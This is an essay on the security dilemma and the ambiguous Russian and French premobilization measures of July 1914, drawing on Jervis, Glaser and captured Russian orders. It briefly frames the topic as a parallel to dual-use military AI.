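# Ambiguous military preparations in July 1914 and the security dilemma, with the parallel in military AI

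## Mobilization, the steps before it, and the security dilemma

Between 23 July and 4 August 1914, a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia grew into a war among the great powers of Europe. Before either had ordered mobilization, Russia and France began taking smaller military steps. They recalled soldiers from leave, guarded railway lines and readied the troops nearest the frontier. A government would take these steps whether it feared an attack or planned one, so Germany had to judge what they meant. Political scientists study this difficulty as part of the security dilemma, in which steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). A program that finds flaws in software can help to repair or exploit them, and an outsider cannot easily tell what a very large data centre is for.

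The crisis began on 28 June, when a Bosnian Serb, Gavrilo Princip, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo. Austria-Hungary's leaders wanted a war with Serbia, and on 5 July the German emperor, Wilhelm II, promised to support them even if that meant war with Russia. Austria-Hungary then wrote an ultimatum that it expected Serbia to refuse. Russia saw itself as Serbia's protector, and France was Russia's ally. 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914* stresses that the Russian and French governments knew little of the plan until Austria-Hungary delivered the ultimatum. Their ambiguous preparations therefore came late in the crisis, after Austria-Hungary and Germany had chosen to risk war with Russia.

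### From a peacetime army to an attack

In 1914, most men in a continental army lived at home as civilians. Young men served for a few years in barracks and then passed into the reserve, from which the state could recall them. Mobilization meant calling up those reservists, along with horses and transport, to bring the army from peace to war strength. A reservist reported to his depot, drew a uniform and a rifle, and joined the conscripts already serving in his regiment.

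Trains then carried the enlarged units to assembly areas near the frontier, on timetables that staff officers had worked out in advance. The army could attack as a whole only after it had assembled. Governments had shaped their railways for this purpose. In *War by train timetable*, Ham quotes a French general, Victor-Bernard Derrécagaix, who wrote in 1885 that his country's first priority must be a network for the fastest possible concentration of men and arms. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia nationalized most of their railways before the war.

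Military staffs found the timetable hard to change once the trains were running. Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had to know by the fifth day of mobilization whether he was fighting Serbia alone or Russia as well, according to *The First World War*, a history of the end of the Habsburg monarchy. Until then, he could stop or reroute the transports without losing much time.

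Premobilization measures came before all this, to guard the frontier and make a later mobilization faster. They typically included cancelling leave, returning regiments from summer exercises to the garrisons where their stores were, posting sentries on bridges and tunnels, and gathering railway wagons. Most have two uses, as when sentries on a bridge stop saboteurs and also keep it intact for troop trains. The covering force, the frontier troops who shield an army while it mobilizes and assembles, also has two uses, because an army needs that shield as much before invading as before digging in.

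Mobilization brought some countries closer to war than others. Russian leaders insisted that theirs did not make war unavoidable, and a mobilized Russian army could in principle wait behind its border while diplomats negotiated. German plans left no time for such a wait because they required seizing the Belgian fortress of Liège early, so German mobilization led almost directly to invasion.

### The order of events

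The table gives the main steps of the five states most closely involved. "Preparatory" marks a step short of mobilization.

| Date | State | Step | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary | Delivers the ultimatum to Serbia at 6 p.m., with forty-eight hours to answer | Diplomacy |
| 24 July | Russia | Ministers agree to seek the Tsar's permission for a partial mobilization, should they need it | Decision in principle |
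| 25 July | Serbia | Mobilizes, and accepts most of the ultimatum but not all | Mobilization |
| 25 July | Austria-Hungary | Breaks off relations and orders partial mobilization, against Serbia | Mobilization |
| 26 July | Russia | Puts the Period Preparatory to War into force | Preparatory |
| 26 July | Germany | Drafts, in secret, a demand that Belgium let German troops through | Preparatory |
| 26–27 July | France | Recalls officers and then men from leave | Preparatory |
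| 28 July | Austria-Hungary | Declares war on Serbia | War |
| 28–29 July | Germany | Brings troops back from training grounds and guards railways | Preparatory |
| 29 July | Russia | Tsar approves general mobilization, withdraws it that evening, and allows partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary | Mobilization |
| 30 July | Russia | Tsar approves general mobilization again, to begin the next day | Mobilization |
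| 30 July | France | Moves part of the covering force up, but holds it about ten kilometres short of the frontier | Preparatory |
| 31 July | Germany | Proclaims "imminent danger of war" and sends ultimatums to Russia and France | Preparatory |
| 31 July | Austria-Hungary | Orders general mobilization | Mobilization |
| 31 July | France | Orders the rest of the covering force into position | Preparatory |
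| 1 August | France, Germany | Order general mobilization within an hour of each other | Mobilization |
| 1 August | Germany | Declares war on Russia | War |
| 2 August | Germany | Invades Luxembourg | War |
| 3 August | Germany | Declares war on France | War |

On 26 July Russia brought into force the Period Preparatory to War, a legal state that set in motion a fixed list of premobilization measures under regulations of 1913. It ordered the mobilization of four military districts three days later, on 29 July. 1914-1918-online conflates the two steps when it describes the measures of 25 and 26 July as a partial mobilization of the four districts. Much of the argument over who moved first depends on whether one counts from the 26th or the 29th.

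Germany also had a legal state that came just before mobilization, called "imminent danger of war." According to Mental Floss' *France Mobilizes, Germany Declares War on Russia*, news of the Russian general mobilization reached Berlin around noon on 31 July, while the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was meeting the war minister and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff. The three agreed at once to ask the Kaiser to proclaim imminent danger of war and to give Russia one last chance to back down before they went further. *The First World War* records that Moltke had already drafted his demand on Belgium on 26 July, the same day that the Russian measures began.

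Germany's war plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly, because the General Staff meant to fight its enemies one after the other. Under the plan that Alfred von Schlieffen left to his successor in 1905, German armies would go around the French fortresses, destroy the French army some forty days after mobilizing, and then take trains east to face Russia. 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning (Germany)* (2021) notes that Schlieffen wrote this when defeat and revolution had crippled the Russian army. From about 1910 German intelligence could see that Russia was learning to mobilize faster, and every day Russia gained left Germany less time to defeat France. In 1913 Moltke cancelled the alternative plan for a main deployment in the east, so Germany could no longer fight Russia without first attacking France. The French and Russian staffs knew the German plan in outline, according to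 the historian Turner, and the Russians intended to send two armies into East Prussia while four others dealt with Austria-Hungary. A premobilization measure that saved Russia two days therefore helped France too, and it put Germany at a disadvantage even if nobody in St Petersburg wanted a war.

### Jervis's two variables

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), is the best-known statement of the security dilemma. It argues that, with no authority above states to enforce their agreements, many of the things a state does to protect itself "decrease the security of others". A householder who bars his windows worries only burglars, but the fleet Britain needed to keep its sea lanes open was also large enough to raid anyone's coast and cut anyone off from their colonies, whatever the British intended.

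People are bad at seeing how their own defensive measures look to the other side. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a possible railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The author wrote that a line built by Britain alone would give it a defensive advantage, while one built by Russia alone would give Russia an offensive advantage. The author concluded that the balance favoured building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

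The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on how much harm a state would suffer if it misjudged a threat. States that can survive a surprise, in Jervis's words, "need not act at the first, and ambiguous, sign of menace". After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear and still have time to respond. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and could not wait, so it interfered in other countries at the first hint of trouble, which alarmed them in turn.

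Jervis adds two variables to this. The first, the offence-defence balance, is whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land or to defend one's own. This balance has two aspects, spending and timing. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, states can avoid arms races. If striking first brings no advantage, they can wait out a crisis without attacking. Timing mattered most in July 1914. The second variable, distinguishability, is how well an observer can tell defensive forces or preparations from offensive ones. Some delegates to the disarmament conferences between the wars thought this was hopeless, since whether a weapon looks defensive or offensive depends on whether the observer is behind it or in front of it. Jervis thinks some distinctions are possible, because fixed forts cannot be used to invade a neighbour and weapons that depend on surprise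 are nearly always for attack. Many other cases depend on circumstances. Anti-aircraft missiles seem purely protective, for example, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them.

Put together, the variables give four possible worlds.

| Advantage | Can rivals tell offence from defence? | What follows, according to Jervis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence | No | "Doubly dangerous": peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | Europe before 1914, as its leaders saw it |
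| Defence | No | A dilemma, but a milder one; peaceful states can often all be safe | Most of history, with forts backed by armies that could also advance |
| Offence | Yes | No dilemma, but aggression can pay; a buildup gives warning | Hypothetical: nuclear powers that keep their missiles in submarines, where hunting submarines is easy |
| Defence | Yes | "Doubly stable" | The same nuclear powers, where hunting submarines is very hard |

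The submarine cases depend on the technology of 1978. Submarine-launched missiles were then probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets. A state that wanted to disarm its rival also needed separate equipment to find the rival's submarines, and the rival could watch for that equipment.

Jervis says no real case fits the doubly dangerous world completely, but Europe before the First World War comes close. Bismarck's wars of German unification had been quick, fairly cheap and decisive, and most leaders expected the next war to be similar. Each side believed that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilization. Each also knew that the other believed this, which made waiting seem even riskier. They also saw little difference between offensive and defensive military postures, so watching the other army more closely did little to reveal whether it meant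 to attack.

His best evidence comes from the navies. Everyone understood that mines, submarines and coastal guns made it futile to attack a fleet in its harbour, and when war came each navy prepared to defend itself. The governments and their quarrels were the same as on land, but the navies were under no comparable pressure to strike first.

The belief was wrong on land, as the trenches soon showed. Jervis concludes that Europe would have been in the doubly stable world if its leaders had understood their own weapons. I think this goes further than his argument supports. Earlier in the same article, he writes that nobody could have distinguished offensive from defensive forces in Europe for most of the period between the Franco-Prussian War and 1914. If that is right, understanding the defensive power of the machine gun would only have moved Europe into the milder dilemma. To reach the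 doubly stable world, governments would also have had to build more fortifications and fewer forces that could move by rail, until rivals could tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis may be assuming that they would have done so.

He concedes that the theory does not easily explain how the same powers got through several earlier crises without a war, and he puts much of the blame for 1914 on bad German policy. Others doubt the theory's variables. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always compete because of it, which would make the safer rows of the table less safe than they look. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, asks whether an offensive advantage has to make things worse, as many scholars have assumed.

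Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive* that belief in attack was a principal cause of the war, and he distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive war. In a pre-emptive war, a state moves because it sees an advantage in moving first or wants to stop its rival from doing so. In a preventive war, it attacks because it expects the balance of power to worsen later. German leaders had both motives in 1914, since they feared an immediate Russian head start and also expected Russia to be too strong for them by 1917. For Van Evera, moving first can mean mobilizing first, without firing a shot. The temptation to do so grows with how secretly a state can mobilize, how far this would shift the ratio of forces, and how much territory that shift would let the state take or hold. Premobilization measures directly affect secrecy and the ratio of forces because they let a state begin before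 it has announced anything.

### What a preparation reveals and what it makes possible

A state's military preparations can alarm a rival by revealing what the state intends, or by changing what it can do next, whatever its intent. People often argue about July 1914 as if only intent mattered, but the two effects need separate treatment.

*The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser, 1997) restates Jervis's theory. A state's arms buildup can weaken its adversary's ability to defend itself and change the adversary's estimate of how "greedy" the state is, meaning how much it wants to expand for reasons other than security. Glaser finds a gap in Jervis's account of greed. Jervis had observed that states that cannot read each other's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser argues that assuming the worst is a logical mistake, because a buildup that carries no new information about motives should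 not change the observer's estimate.

Suppose, for illustration, that German officials put the chance that Russia means to attack at one in three, and that a frightened Russia and an aggressive Russia would each recall soldiers from leave nine times out of ten. News of the recall should leave the estimate at one in three. If a frightened Russia would recall them only half as often as an aggressive one, the news should double the odds of an intended attack from 1:2 to 1:1, raising the estimate to one in two.

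Let *p* be the chance that Russia means to attack, *L* what Germany loses by waiting if it does, and *C* what Germany loses by acting if it does not. Acting looks better when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. If *p* is one in three, *L* must be more than twice *C*. A recall of soldiers that reveals nothing about intent leaves *p* unchanged but raises *L*, because it makes Russia more capable of attacking soon. Germany can therefore switch from waiting to acting without learning anything about Russian motives. Much of *L* was of Germany's own making, because its war plan allowed forty days to defeat France, which made each lost day more damaging.

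Glaser, drawing on the political scientist Andrew Kydd, describes one way rational governments can also grow more suspicious. If Berlin thought it at all possible that St Petersburg already felt safe from Germany, Russian preparations would look unnecessary for defence and count as some evidence of greed. Berlin had weak grounds for that inference in July 1914, because it had backed the ultimatum that alarmed Russia and should have expected Russia to be frightened.

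### The price of reassurance

Judging a state's motives correctly matters because the right response depends on them. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it with strength and resolve (Glaser, 2024, *Fear Factor*), but the same display can increase the fear that drives an insecure state's behaviour. A peaceful state therefore has good reason to prove that it is peaceful, but doing so requires some sacrifice.

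Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state which wants only security must often make itself more vulnerable to show it. A concession is convincing only if a greedy state would refuse to make it, and such concessions tend to involve giving up things a nervous state also wants to keep. Montgomery thinks this problem remains even in Jervis's doubly stable world, where defence has the advantage. Every state there adopts defensive forces, including the greedy ones, so having them proves little, and a state must make large concessions before others draw conclusions about its motives. Jervis had recognized part of this problem when he noted that aggressors also want forts, to hold one frontier while they attack across another. Montgomery argues that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only where offence and defence are distinguishable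 and neither has the advantage.

France did attempt such a concession when it held its troops ten kilometres back from the border, although 1914-1918-online attributes the order largely to the wish to keep Britain's support, since no accidental clash could then make France look like the aggressor. Russia had less room for concessions. To convince Germany of its peaceful intent in the last week of July, it would have had to keep its soldiers on leave and make no preparations while Austria-Hungary mobilized against Serbia. If that had failed, Russia's army, which needed the most time to get ready, would have started last.

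## Russia's Period Preparatory to War, 24 to 30 July 1914

Well before the crisis, Russian staff officers had planned for the problem of being the last to start mobilizing. They wrote a regulation that let the government do much of the work of mobilization without ordering it. A commission under General Alexander Lukomsky, head of the General Staff's mobilization department, had a draft ready by early May 1912, according to 1914-1918-online, and the Tsar approved it the next year.

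Sources disagree on the day because Russia still used the Julian calendar, which ran thirteen days behind the Western one. Copies that German troops captured during the war are dated 17 February 1913, which was 2 March in the West. 1914-1918-online gives 2 March as the Russian date and 15 March as the Western one, so it has probably converted the date twice.

The captured copies appeared in German translation in *Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* ("Russia's mobilization for the World War", 1919), which set out the German General Staff's case that Russia had prepared for war in secret. The book is partisan, and its commentary often goes further than the Russian orders in its appendices. Those orders are still direct evidence of what units had to do, although they are extracts for particular commands and omit some of the numbered items.

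The regulation defined the Period Preparatory to War as the time of diplomatic complications before hostilities begin. During it, every government department had to take the steps needed for mobilization and the army's assembly on the threatened frontier to succeed. According to 1914-1918-online, the ministers of war, the navy and foreign affairs first had to agree that war was inevitable. An emergency cabinet meeting would then examine their finding and send it to the Tsar.

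The captured extracts set a lower threshold for starting the period: the Council of Ministers fixes the start according to how negotiations are going, and the Tsar confirms it. This difference matters because ministers who had formally declared war inevitable could hardly have negotiated in good faith the next day. The drafters apparently thought a period could end peacefully, since one measure required units to collect their war maps and hand them back if no mobilization order came.

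The planners sorted the measures by source of funding. Ordinary budgets covered those in the first schedule, while most of those in the second needed extra credits. The planners expected five ministries to spend a total of about 50 million roubles if the tension arose on the western border, over 20 million in the Far East, about 13 million in Turkestan and almost 12 million in the Caucasus.

Ministers could also choose how much of the country to alert. The war and navy ministers decided whether the first schedule applied everywhere or only opposite the likely enemy. The second schedule needed a further decision from the Council of Ministers, which had to name the regions and could omit measures. A government that wanted to show Germany it was preparing only against Austria-Hungary could have used both controls.

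### The two schedules

The table sorts the main measures by whether they guard the country, speed up a later mobilization, or do both.

| Measure | Schedule | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Putting extra security on state factories and stores | 1 | Guards |
| Moving gold and securities from the frontier to the interior | 1 | Guards |
| Laying mines at naval ports | 2 | Guards |
| Sending parties to destroy stretches of railway | 2 | Guards |
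| Sending units their transport plans, in sealed packets that they may open only on mobilization | 1 | Speeds mobilization |
| Posting wartime commandants to railway junctions and managers to railway food stations | 1 | Speeds mobilization |
| Checking mobilization orders, billets and bake ovens | 1 | Speeds mobilization |
| Reshoeing horses, fitting harness, buying missing baggage horses | 1 | Speeds mobilization |
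| Recalling men from leave and returning units to their garrisons | 1 | Both |
| Keeping men whose service has ended | 1 | Both |
| Calling reservists and militiamen to exercises, within the year's budget | 1 | Both |
| Moving frontier cavalry and infantry into covering positions | 1 | Both |
| Starting military censorship and tightening counter-espionage | 1 | Both |
| Placing a military guard on the railways | 2 | Both |
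| Calling reservists and militiamen to exercises beyond the year's budget | 2 | Both |
| Building up stores in fortresses and in the assembly area | 2 | Both |
| Clearing locomotives and wagons from frontier lines | 2 | Both |

The demolition parties look the most clearly defensive. An army that meant to invade Germany by rail within days would want the frontier lines intact, though it could also send the parties as a precaution and never use them. Clearing the rolling stock would keep engines out of German hands, but it would also make wagons available to bring troops from the interior.

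Each measure could serve defense as well as attack. This gave Germany little reassurance, because a Russian offensive would have begun with the same steps. Under the plan that Russia's generals agreed on in 1912, their armies would attack Germany and Austria-Hungary without waiting for general mobilization to finish. Each day saved in preparation therefore brought that attack closer, while also shortening the time in which the army could not defend itself properly.

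The covering force best shows how hard these preparations were to interpret. In the frontier districts, cavalry and nearby infantry had to take up their covering positions "under the cloak of manoeuvres". A German patrol that saw a Russian cavalry regiment arrive at the border could not tell whether it was a defensive screen or the advance guard of an attack. Russian officers who followed their instructions would also have said that the regiment was on an exercise.

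The training call-ups left the largest loophole. Russia had planned to train 490,000 reservists and 400,000 militiamen in 1914, by the German General Staff's count, compared with a combined 456,000 in 1911. The first schedule let the government use the rest of that year's training programme to reinforce the frontier corps. It assigned reservists to units according to the mobilization tables as far as possible, so a regiment could receive many of its wartime soldiers without a mobilization order. But the call-up needed a separate decision by the Tsar and an order from the war minister, so an order applying the schedule to a division does not prove that the reservists arrived.

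The measures in the second schedule were more open and were reserved for a further worsening of relations, according to *Предмобилизационное планирование в Российской империи* ("Pre-mobilization planning in the Russian Empire"), an unsigned Russian summary. Soldiers guarding every railway bridge are much easier to notice than a clerk checking lists. The regulation allowed Russia to begin quietly and take the more visible steps only if diplomacy was failing.

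### The decisions of 24 and 25 July

On the morning of 24 July the foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, telephoned Tsar Nicholas II about the Austro-Hungarian ultimatum. Vandenbroeck, in *The Real Russian Origins of the First World War*, takes this account from the memoirs of the finance minister, Peter Bark, who was about to have an audience with the Tsar. Sazonov thought Berlin and Vienna had designed the ultimatum to bring on a European war while they were stronger. Nicholas thought Sazonov tended to exaggerate, and could not believe that his cousin Wilhelm would start such a war over the Balkans.

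The ministers met at three that afternoon. Bark recalled that Sazonov argued Russia had given way to Germany ever since 1905 and that each retreat had encouraged new demands. Sazonov said that if Russia abandoned Serbia now, it would lose its authority in the Balkans and face war later anyway. He admitted that a war would be very dangerous, especially if Britain stayed out. Alexander Krivoshein, the agriculture minister, said that nobody in Russia wanted war and that rearmament was unfinished, but that the public would not understand a timid government. Bark thought Krivoshein's speech influenced the decision most. This account comes from Bark's memoir, retold at second hand, and may be tidier than what people actually said.

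The Council's journal is firmer evidence, and it appears in English in the World War I Document Archive's *Russian Memorandum of Advice to Serbia* (1914). The ministers agreed to ask the other powers to get the deadline extended. They would advise Serbia not to fight an invasion it could not resist, and to leave its fate to the great powers. They also authorized the war and navy ministers to ask the Tsar, "according to the progress of events", to mobilize the Kiev, Odessa, Moscow and Kazan military districts and the fleet. The war minister would start gathering war material at once, and the finance minister would bring home state money from Germany and Austria.

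This conditional plan left out Warsaw and Vilna, the two districts on the German frontier. But the ministers had written only of the Black Sea fleet, and the Tsar added the word "Baltic" in his own hand. Since Germany had a Baltic coast and Austria-Hungary did not, a mobilization aimed at Austria-Hungary now included, even on paper, a force that could only be facing Germany.

The Tsar then held a council at Krasnoe Selo, the army's summer camp outside the capital. Most accounts date it to 25 July, but General Sergei Dobrorolsky, the General Staff's main adviser on mobilization, placed it a day earlier in his recollections, which Frantz summarizes in *Die russische Mobilmachung 1914*. On 25 July the British ambassador, George Buchanan, warned Sazonov that Germany would probably declare war at once if Russia mobilized. The new regulation offered a way to save time without mobilizing.

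The General Staff telegraphed its instructions from the afternoon of 25 July into the early hours of 26 July. Troops across European Russia had to return from their summer camps to their garrisons, and a telegram of 25 July to the Warsaw district's chief of staff confirms the order. On 26 July General Nikolai Martos, commander of the XV Army Corps at Warsaw, wrote to one of his divisions that the Tsar had ordered the Period Preparatory to War to begin that day "in the whole territory of European Russia". He told the division to carry out every measure in both schedules that fell to the troops and their administration.

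Russia used neither of the controls the regulation gave it. It applied the measures in Warsaw and Vilna as well as in Kiev and Odessa, and it began the second schedule on the same day as the first. Dobrorolsky's later writings suggest why the staff would have wanted this. Germany and Austria-Hungary were such close allies that Russian officers thought a war with both was the most likely outcome, so leaving the German frontier unprepared would have seemed reckless to them. As a result, Germany lost two possible signs that Russia was preparing against Austria-Hungary alone.

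### Why Russia wanted the time

By 1913 the Russian General Staff expected mobilization to take thirteen to fifteen days, compared with sixteen to eighteen in 1911, according to 1914-1918-online. It expected Germany to be ready in the east after twelve days and Austria-Hungary after sixteen. By these estimates, Russia had almost caught up with Germany. But troops from the Caucasus and Turkestan would need forty days to arrive, and the army could not do without them for long.

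In November 1912, a conference of four Russian generals expected the Austrians to be able to attack on the fifteenth or sixteenth day of their mobilization. Russia's south-western armies would have to protect their own assembly and slow the enemy during a first phase lasting until the thirty-fifth to thirty-seventh day. The generals feared above all that the Austrians would defeat the Russian forces piece by piece before they had assembled. They wanted Russia to announce its mobilization at about the same time as Austria-Hungary, without losing a minute.

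Austria-Hungary ordered partial mobilization against Serbia on 25 July, so by that reasoning Russia was already late. Sazonov told the German ambassador, Friedrich von Pourtalès, that Russia was making certain preparations to avoid being taken by surprise. The Tsar had the same worry five days later. According to *Tsar and the War*, a newspaper report of Sazonov's later account, the Tsar complained that Germany wanted Russia to stop mobilizing but did not mention the Austrians. He said it would be madness to agree, because it would leave Russia "disarmed before Austria".

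Sazonov's concern for Serbia and for Russia's standing suggests another reason for the preparations. They could show Vienna that Russia would not back down this time, and might persuade it to negotiate. This purpose was hard to reconcile with secrecy, because the preparations could not deter Vienna unless it noticed them. The government seems to have wanted Vienna to take Russia's resolve seriously while keeping Germany from learning how far the preparations had gone.

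Dobrorolsky also recalled that Russia still needed peace in 1914. The army had begun a large reform the year before and expected to complete much of it by 1915. It hoped that by the end of 1914 each military district would be able to mobilize by itself, which would have made a partial mobilization far easier. A government that expected to be stronger within a year or two had good reason to put off a war. Dobrorolsky was defending his old department, but the dates of the reform support him on this.

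### What happened between 26 and 30 July

Captured Russian files confirm some of the movements. The 6th Hussar Regiment and a mounted engineer detachment reached Mława, near the East Prussian border, by midday on 27 July. The fortress town of Kovno was under a state of war from 26 July. Two cavalry regiments had returned to their frontier garrisons at Szczuczyn and Grajewo by 28 July. On 30 July an infantry battalion and a Cossack regiment arrived at Kalisz and Częstochowa, opposite German Silesia and Posen.

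*Rußlands Mobilmachung für den Weltkrieg* adds a count from prisoners' statements of when units left their garrisons for the frontier.

| Date | Units leaving for the frontier |
|---|---|
| 23 July | 1 |
| 24 July | 2 |
| 25 July | 1 |
| 26 July | 5 |
| 27 July | 5 |
| 28 July | 4 |
| 29 July | 1 |
| 30 July | 18 |
| 31 July | 35 |

The figures are rough, because prisoners may misremember dates and German interrogators had not processed all their material. If the figures are approximately right, they weaken the book's argument, because most of the movement came with mobilization. Some units left during the first days of the preparatory period, but only nineteen left in the seven days to 29 July, compared with fifty-three in the next two days, after mobilization orders had gone out.

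Meanwhile, the General Staff was arguing over which kind of mobilization to order. Its chief, Nikolai Yanushkevich, had asked Dobrorolsky on 24 July for the papers on partial mobilization, and Dobrorolsky told him there was no such plan. The staff would have to improvise a new deployment against Austria-Hungary, one that left the northern edge of Austrian Galicia uncovered because the troops who should have faced it belonged to the Warsaw district.

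Frantz, an archivist at the German national archive, adds two practical difficulties. Many units from the Moscow and Kazan districts had their assembly areas inside the Warsaw district, which would not be mobilizing. Moscow and Kazan also held most of the reservists that other districts would need. If Russia called up these reservists for a war with Austria-Hungary and then had to mobilize against Germany a few days later, the second mobilization could break down.

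Yanushkevich came to share this view but could not at first persuade the court or the cabinet. Dobrorolsky counted Sazonov among the optimists until 28 July, when Sazonov told Yanushkevich that a general war was unavoidable and that Russia should delay no longer. That evening the staff prepared two orders, one for general and one for partial mobilization. According to 1914-1918-online, the three ministers had to find war inevitable before the preparatory period could begin. If that is correct, Dobrorolsky's account implies that Sazonov agreed to the period before he believed war was inevitable.

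On the morning of 29 July, Yanushkevich gave Dobrorolsky the order for general mobilization, which the Tsar had already signed. Dobrorolsky spent most of the day collecting the signatures of three ministers. At about 9:30 p.m. he was at the telegraph office, ready to send the order, when Yanushkevich telephoned to stop him. The Tsar had decided on partial mobilization instead, and that order went out around midnight. It called up every reservist in the four districts, as well as sailors from the provinces around the Baltic.

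Some local commands had already acted before the government did. Earlier on the 29th, or possibly that evening, Yanushkevich telegraphed Warsaw that 30 July would be the first day of general mobilization and that the formal announcement would follow. In Grodno, General Sergei Scheidemann mobilized his corps on 30 July, presumably because of a similar message. Officials in two Polish districts put up mobilization notices on the 29th. Frantz suggests the staff was trying to warn the troops of an order it expected to send within hours, and he does not think this shows it acting behind the Tsar's back.

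The following day Yanushkevich persuaded Sazonov to press the Tsar again. At about one in the afternoon Sazonov rang to say that the Tsar had agreed to general mobilization. "Now give your orders, General," he said, and told Yanushkevich to disappear for the rest of the day so that nobody could reach him with another change of mind. The order went out a few minutes after six.

### Secrecy and assurances

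The government meant to keep the preparatory measures quiet. The regulation required officials to send their orders in cipher. On 26 July the government banned the press from publishing specified kinds of army and naval news for a year. After Martos's order, the corps staff telephoned the division to ask it to work "without excitement" and to avoid unnecessary announcements.

Despite extensive secrecy, Russia could not hide that something was happening, and its officials did not deny it. On 26 July, Germany's General Staff recorded a conversation in which Sazonov guaranteed to Pourtalès that Russia had issued no mobilization order. That evening the war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, gave the German military attaché his word of honour on the same point. He said the army was only making preparations and had not called up a single reservist or requisitioned a single horse.

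Sukhomlinov may have been telling the truth in a narrow sense. Under the schedules, the army could grow without calling anyone up, by keeping soldiers whose service was ending, and it could buy baggage horses instead of requisitioning them. The German book asserts that requisitioning began everywhere on 26 July, well beyond what the regulation allowed, but its only evidence is unspecified later reports from occupied territory. If those reports were right, Sukhomlinov either lied or did not know what his districts were doing.

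Yanushkevich's assurance is harder to defend. At three in the afternoon on 29 July, he told the attaché that nothing had changed in three days and gave his solemn word that nobody had yet called up any man or horse anywhere. By Dobrorolsky's account, Yanushkevich had handed over the Tsar's signed order for general mobilization that same morning. Even if nobody had yet been called up, his claim that nothing had changed was false in the way that mattered most to Germany. The attaché had many reports of call-ups and concluded that the general was trying to mislead him. That evening the Russian government officially informed Germany of the partial mobilization.

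In *New Light on 1914?* by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that the Russians and the French were duplicitous about their preparations, and that this shows they knew the risks they were running. He is probably right that they knew the risks, particularly after Buchanan's warning. It is much harder to infer their aims from the deception. A government planning an attack would hide its preparations to gain a head start, but a frightened government would also hide them if it expected Germany to mobilize on learning of them. The deception made Russia's honest assurances less useful, because the attaché could no longer rely on a Russian general's word of honour.

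The most incriminating text comes from the 1912 conference, where four generals, including Mikhail Alekseev, discussed supply lines for a war with Austria-Hungary during the winter crisis of 1912 to 1913. They wanted to abolish a rule that made announcing mobilization a declaration of war. They wrote that it could be useful to assemble the army without opening hostilities, so that the enemy would still have some hope of avoiding war. They also wrote that diplomatic negotiations should mask the Russian measures and calm the enemy's fears as far as possible, and that Russia must do this if it gained a few days.

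In the German translation, the generals recommend "sham" negotiations, but the original Russian word, given in a footnote, is *iskusnymi*, which means "skilful". The mistranslation adds the suggestion that the talks would be insincere. Even the correct wording makes it hard to separate Russian diplomacy in July 1914 from military planning, because the generals plainly saw talks as a way to gain time.

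But the document has limits as evidence about 1914. Lukomsky's commission had finished its draft six months before the generals met, so the regulation did not grow out of their advice. Nothing in the protocol shows that the government adopted their proposal to change the rule. Their first reason for the change was also sensible, since treating mobilization as war could cause grave misunderstandings with countries that Russia did not intend to fight, or not at once. Separating the two would have helped a Russian government that wanted to mobilize and then wait as much as one that wanted to attack by surprise.

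### Whether this was already mobilization

The German General Staff's book claims that the preparatory period brought every active unit in European Russia to a war footing, lacking only a few men and some horses. The American historian Sean McMeekin has revived a version of this view by calling the measures a secret mobilization. He argues that the partial mobilization was a diplomatic trick to persuade France and Britain that Russia was not giving Germany a reason for war. He relies heavily on Dobrorolsky, who wrote that war was certain after the decisions of 24 and 25 July.

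In *Мобилизация как провокация?* ("Mobilization as provocation?"), Tarasov (2023) traces how translation changed that sentence. Dobrorolsky wrote his account in exile in Yugoslavia, and it appeared in Russian in 1921, in German in 1922 and in French in 1923. In the original, war was already *predreshena*, an impersonal, fatalistic word meaning something like "foreordained". The German and French translators turned this into a "decided matter". McMeekin then has "already a settled matter", and Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers*, has "already a decided thing". The English versions sound as though the Russian government had decided on war. Tarasov notes that the original could even mean that Germany had settled the question and Russia was reacting too late.

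Dobrorolsky's foresight is also open to doubt, however one translates him. He wanted to show that he alone among his colleagues had understood from the start that Russia could not avoid a war with Germany, and he wrote after events had proved him right. In a 1929 book he also qualified his account of partial mobilization, writing that the four districts could have mobilized without delay and that the danger lay in having to add a general mobilization afterwards. This undermines McMeekin's claim that a partial mobilization was technically impossible and therefore a pretence. Partial mobilization was a bad plan, but ministers who did not run the railways could sincerely have believed in it.

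Clark uses the same sentence more cautiously. He thinks the decision for partial mobilization narrowed the options and made a peaceful outcome hard to imagine, but not impossible. Dominic Lieven draws nearly the opposite lesson from Dobrorolsky's memoir, which describes how reluctantly Russian ministers signed the order for general mobilization. The interior minister prayed in his office, and the navy minister could hardly believe the order, saying the fleet was in no state to fight Germany. Lieven concludes that, despite the military preparations, diplomats could still decide Europe's fate for several more days.

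Anthony Heywood and Bruce Menning answer the charge of secret mobilization more directly. They find that the orders of 24 and 25 July were meant to make the army ready but stopped short of mobilization. According to Tarasov's summary, Russia neither ordered units towards the frontier nor moved them there by rail on those two days. This is a strong argument against dating Russian mobilization to 24 or 25 July. It is less relevant to the days after 26 July, when the first schedule required frontier troops to take up covering positions and the 6th Hussars accordingly arrived at Mława.

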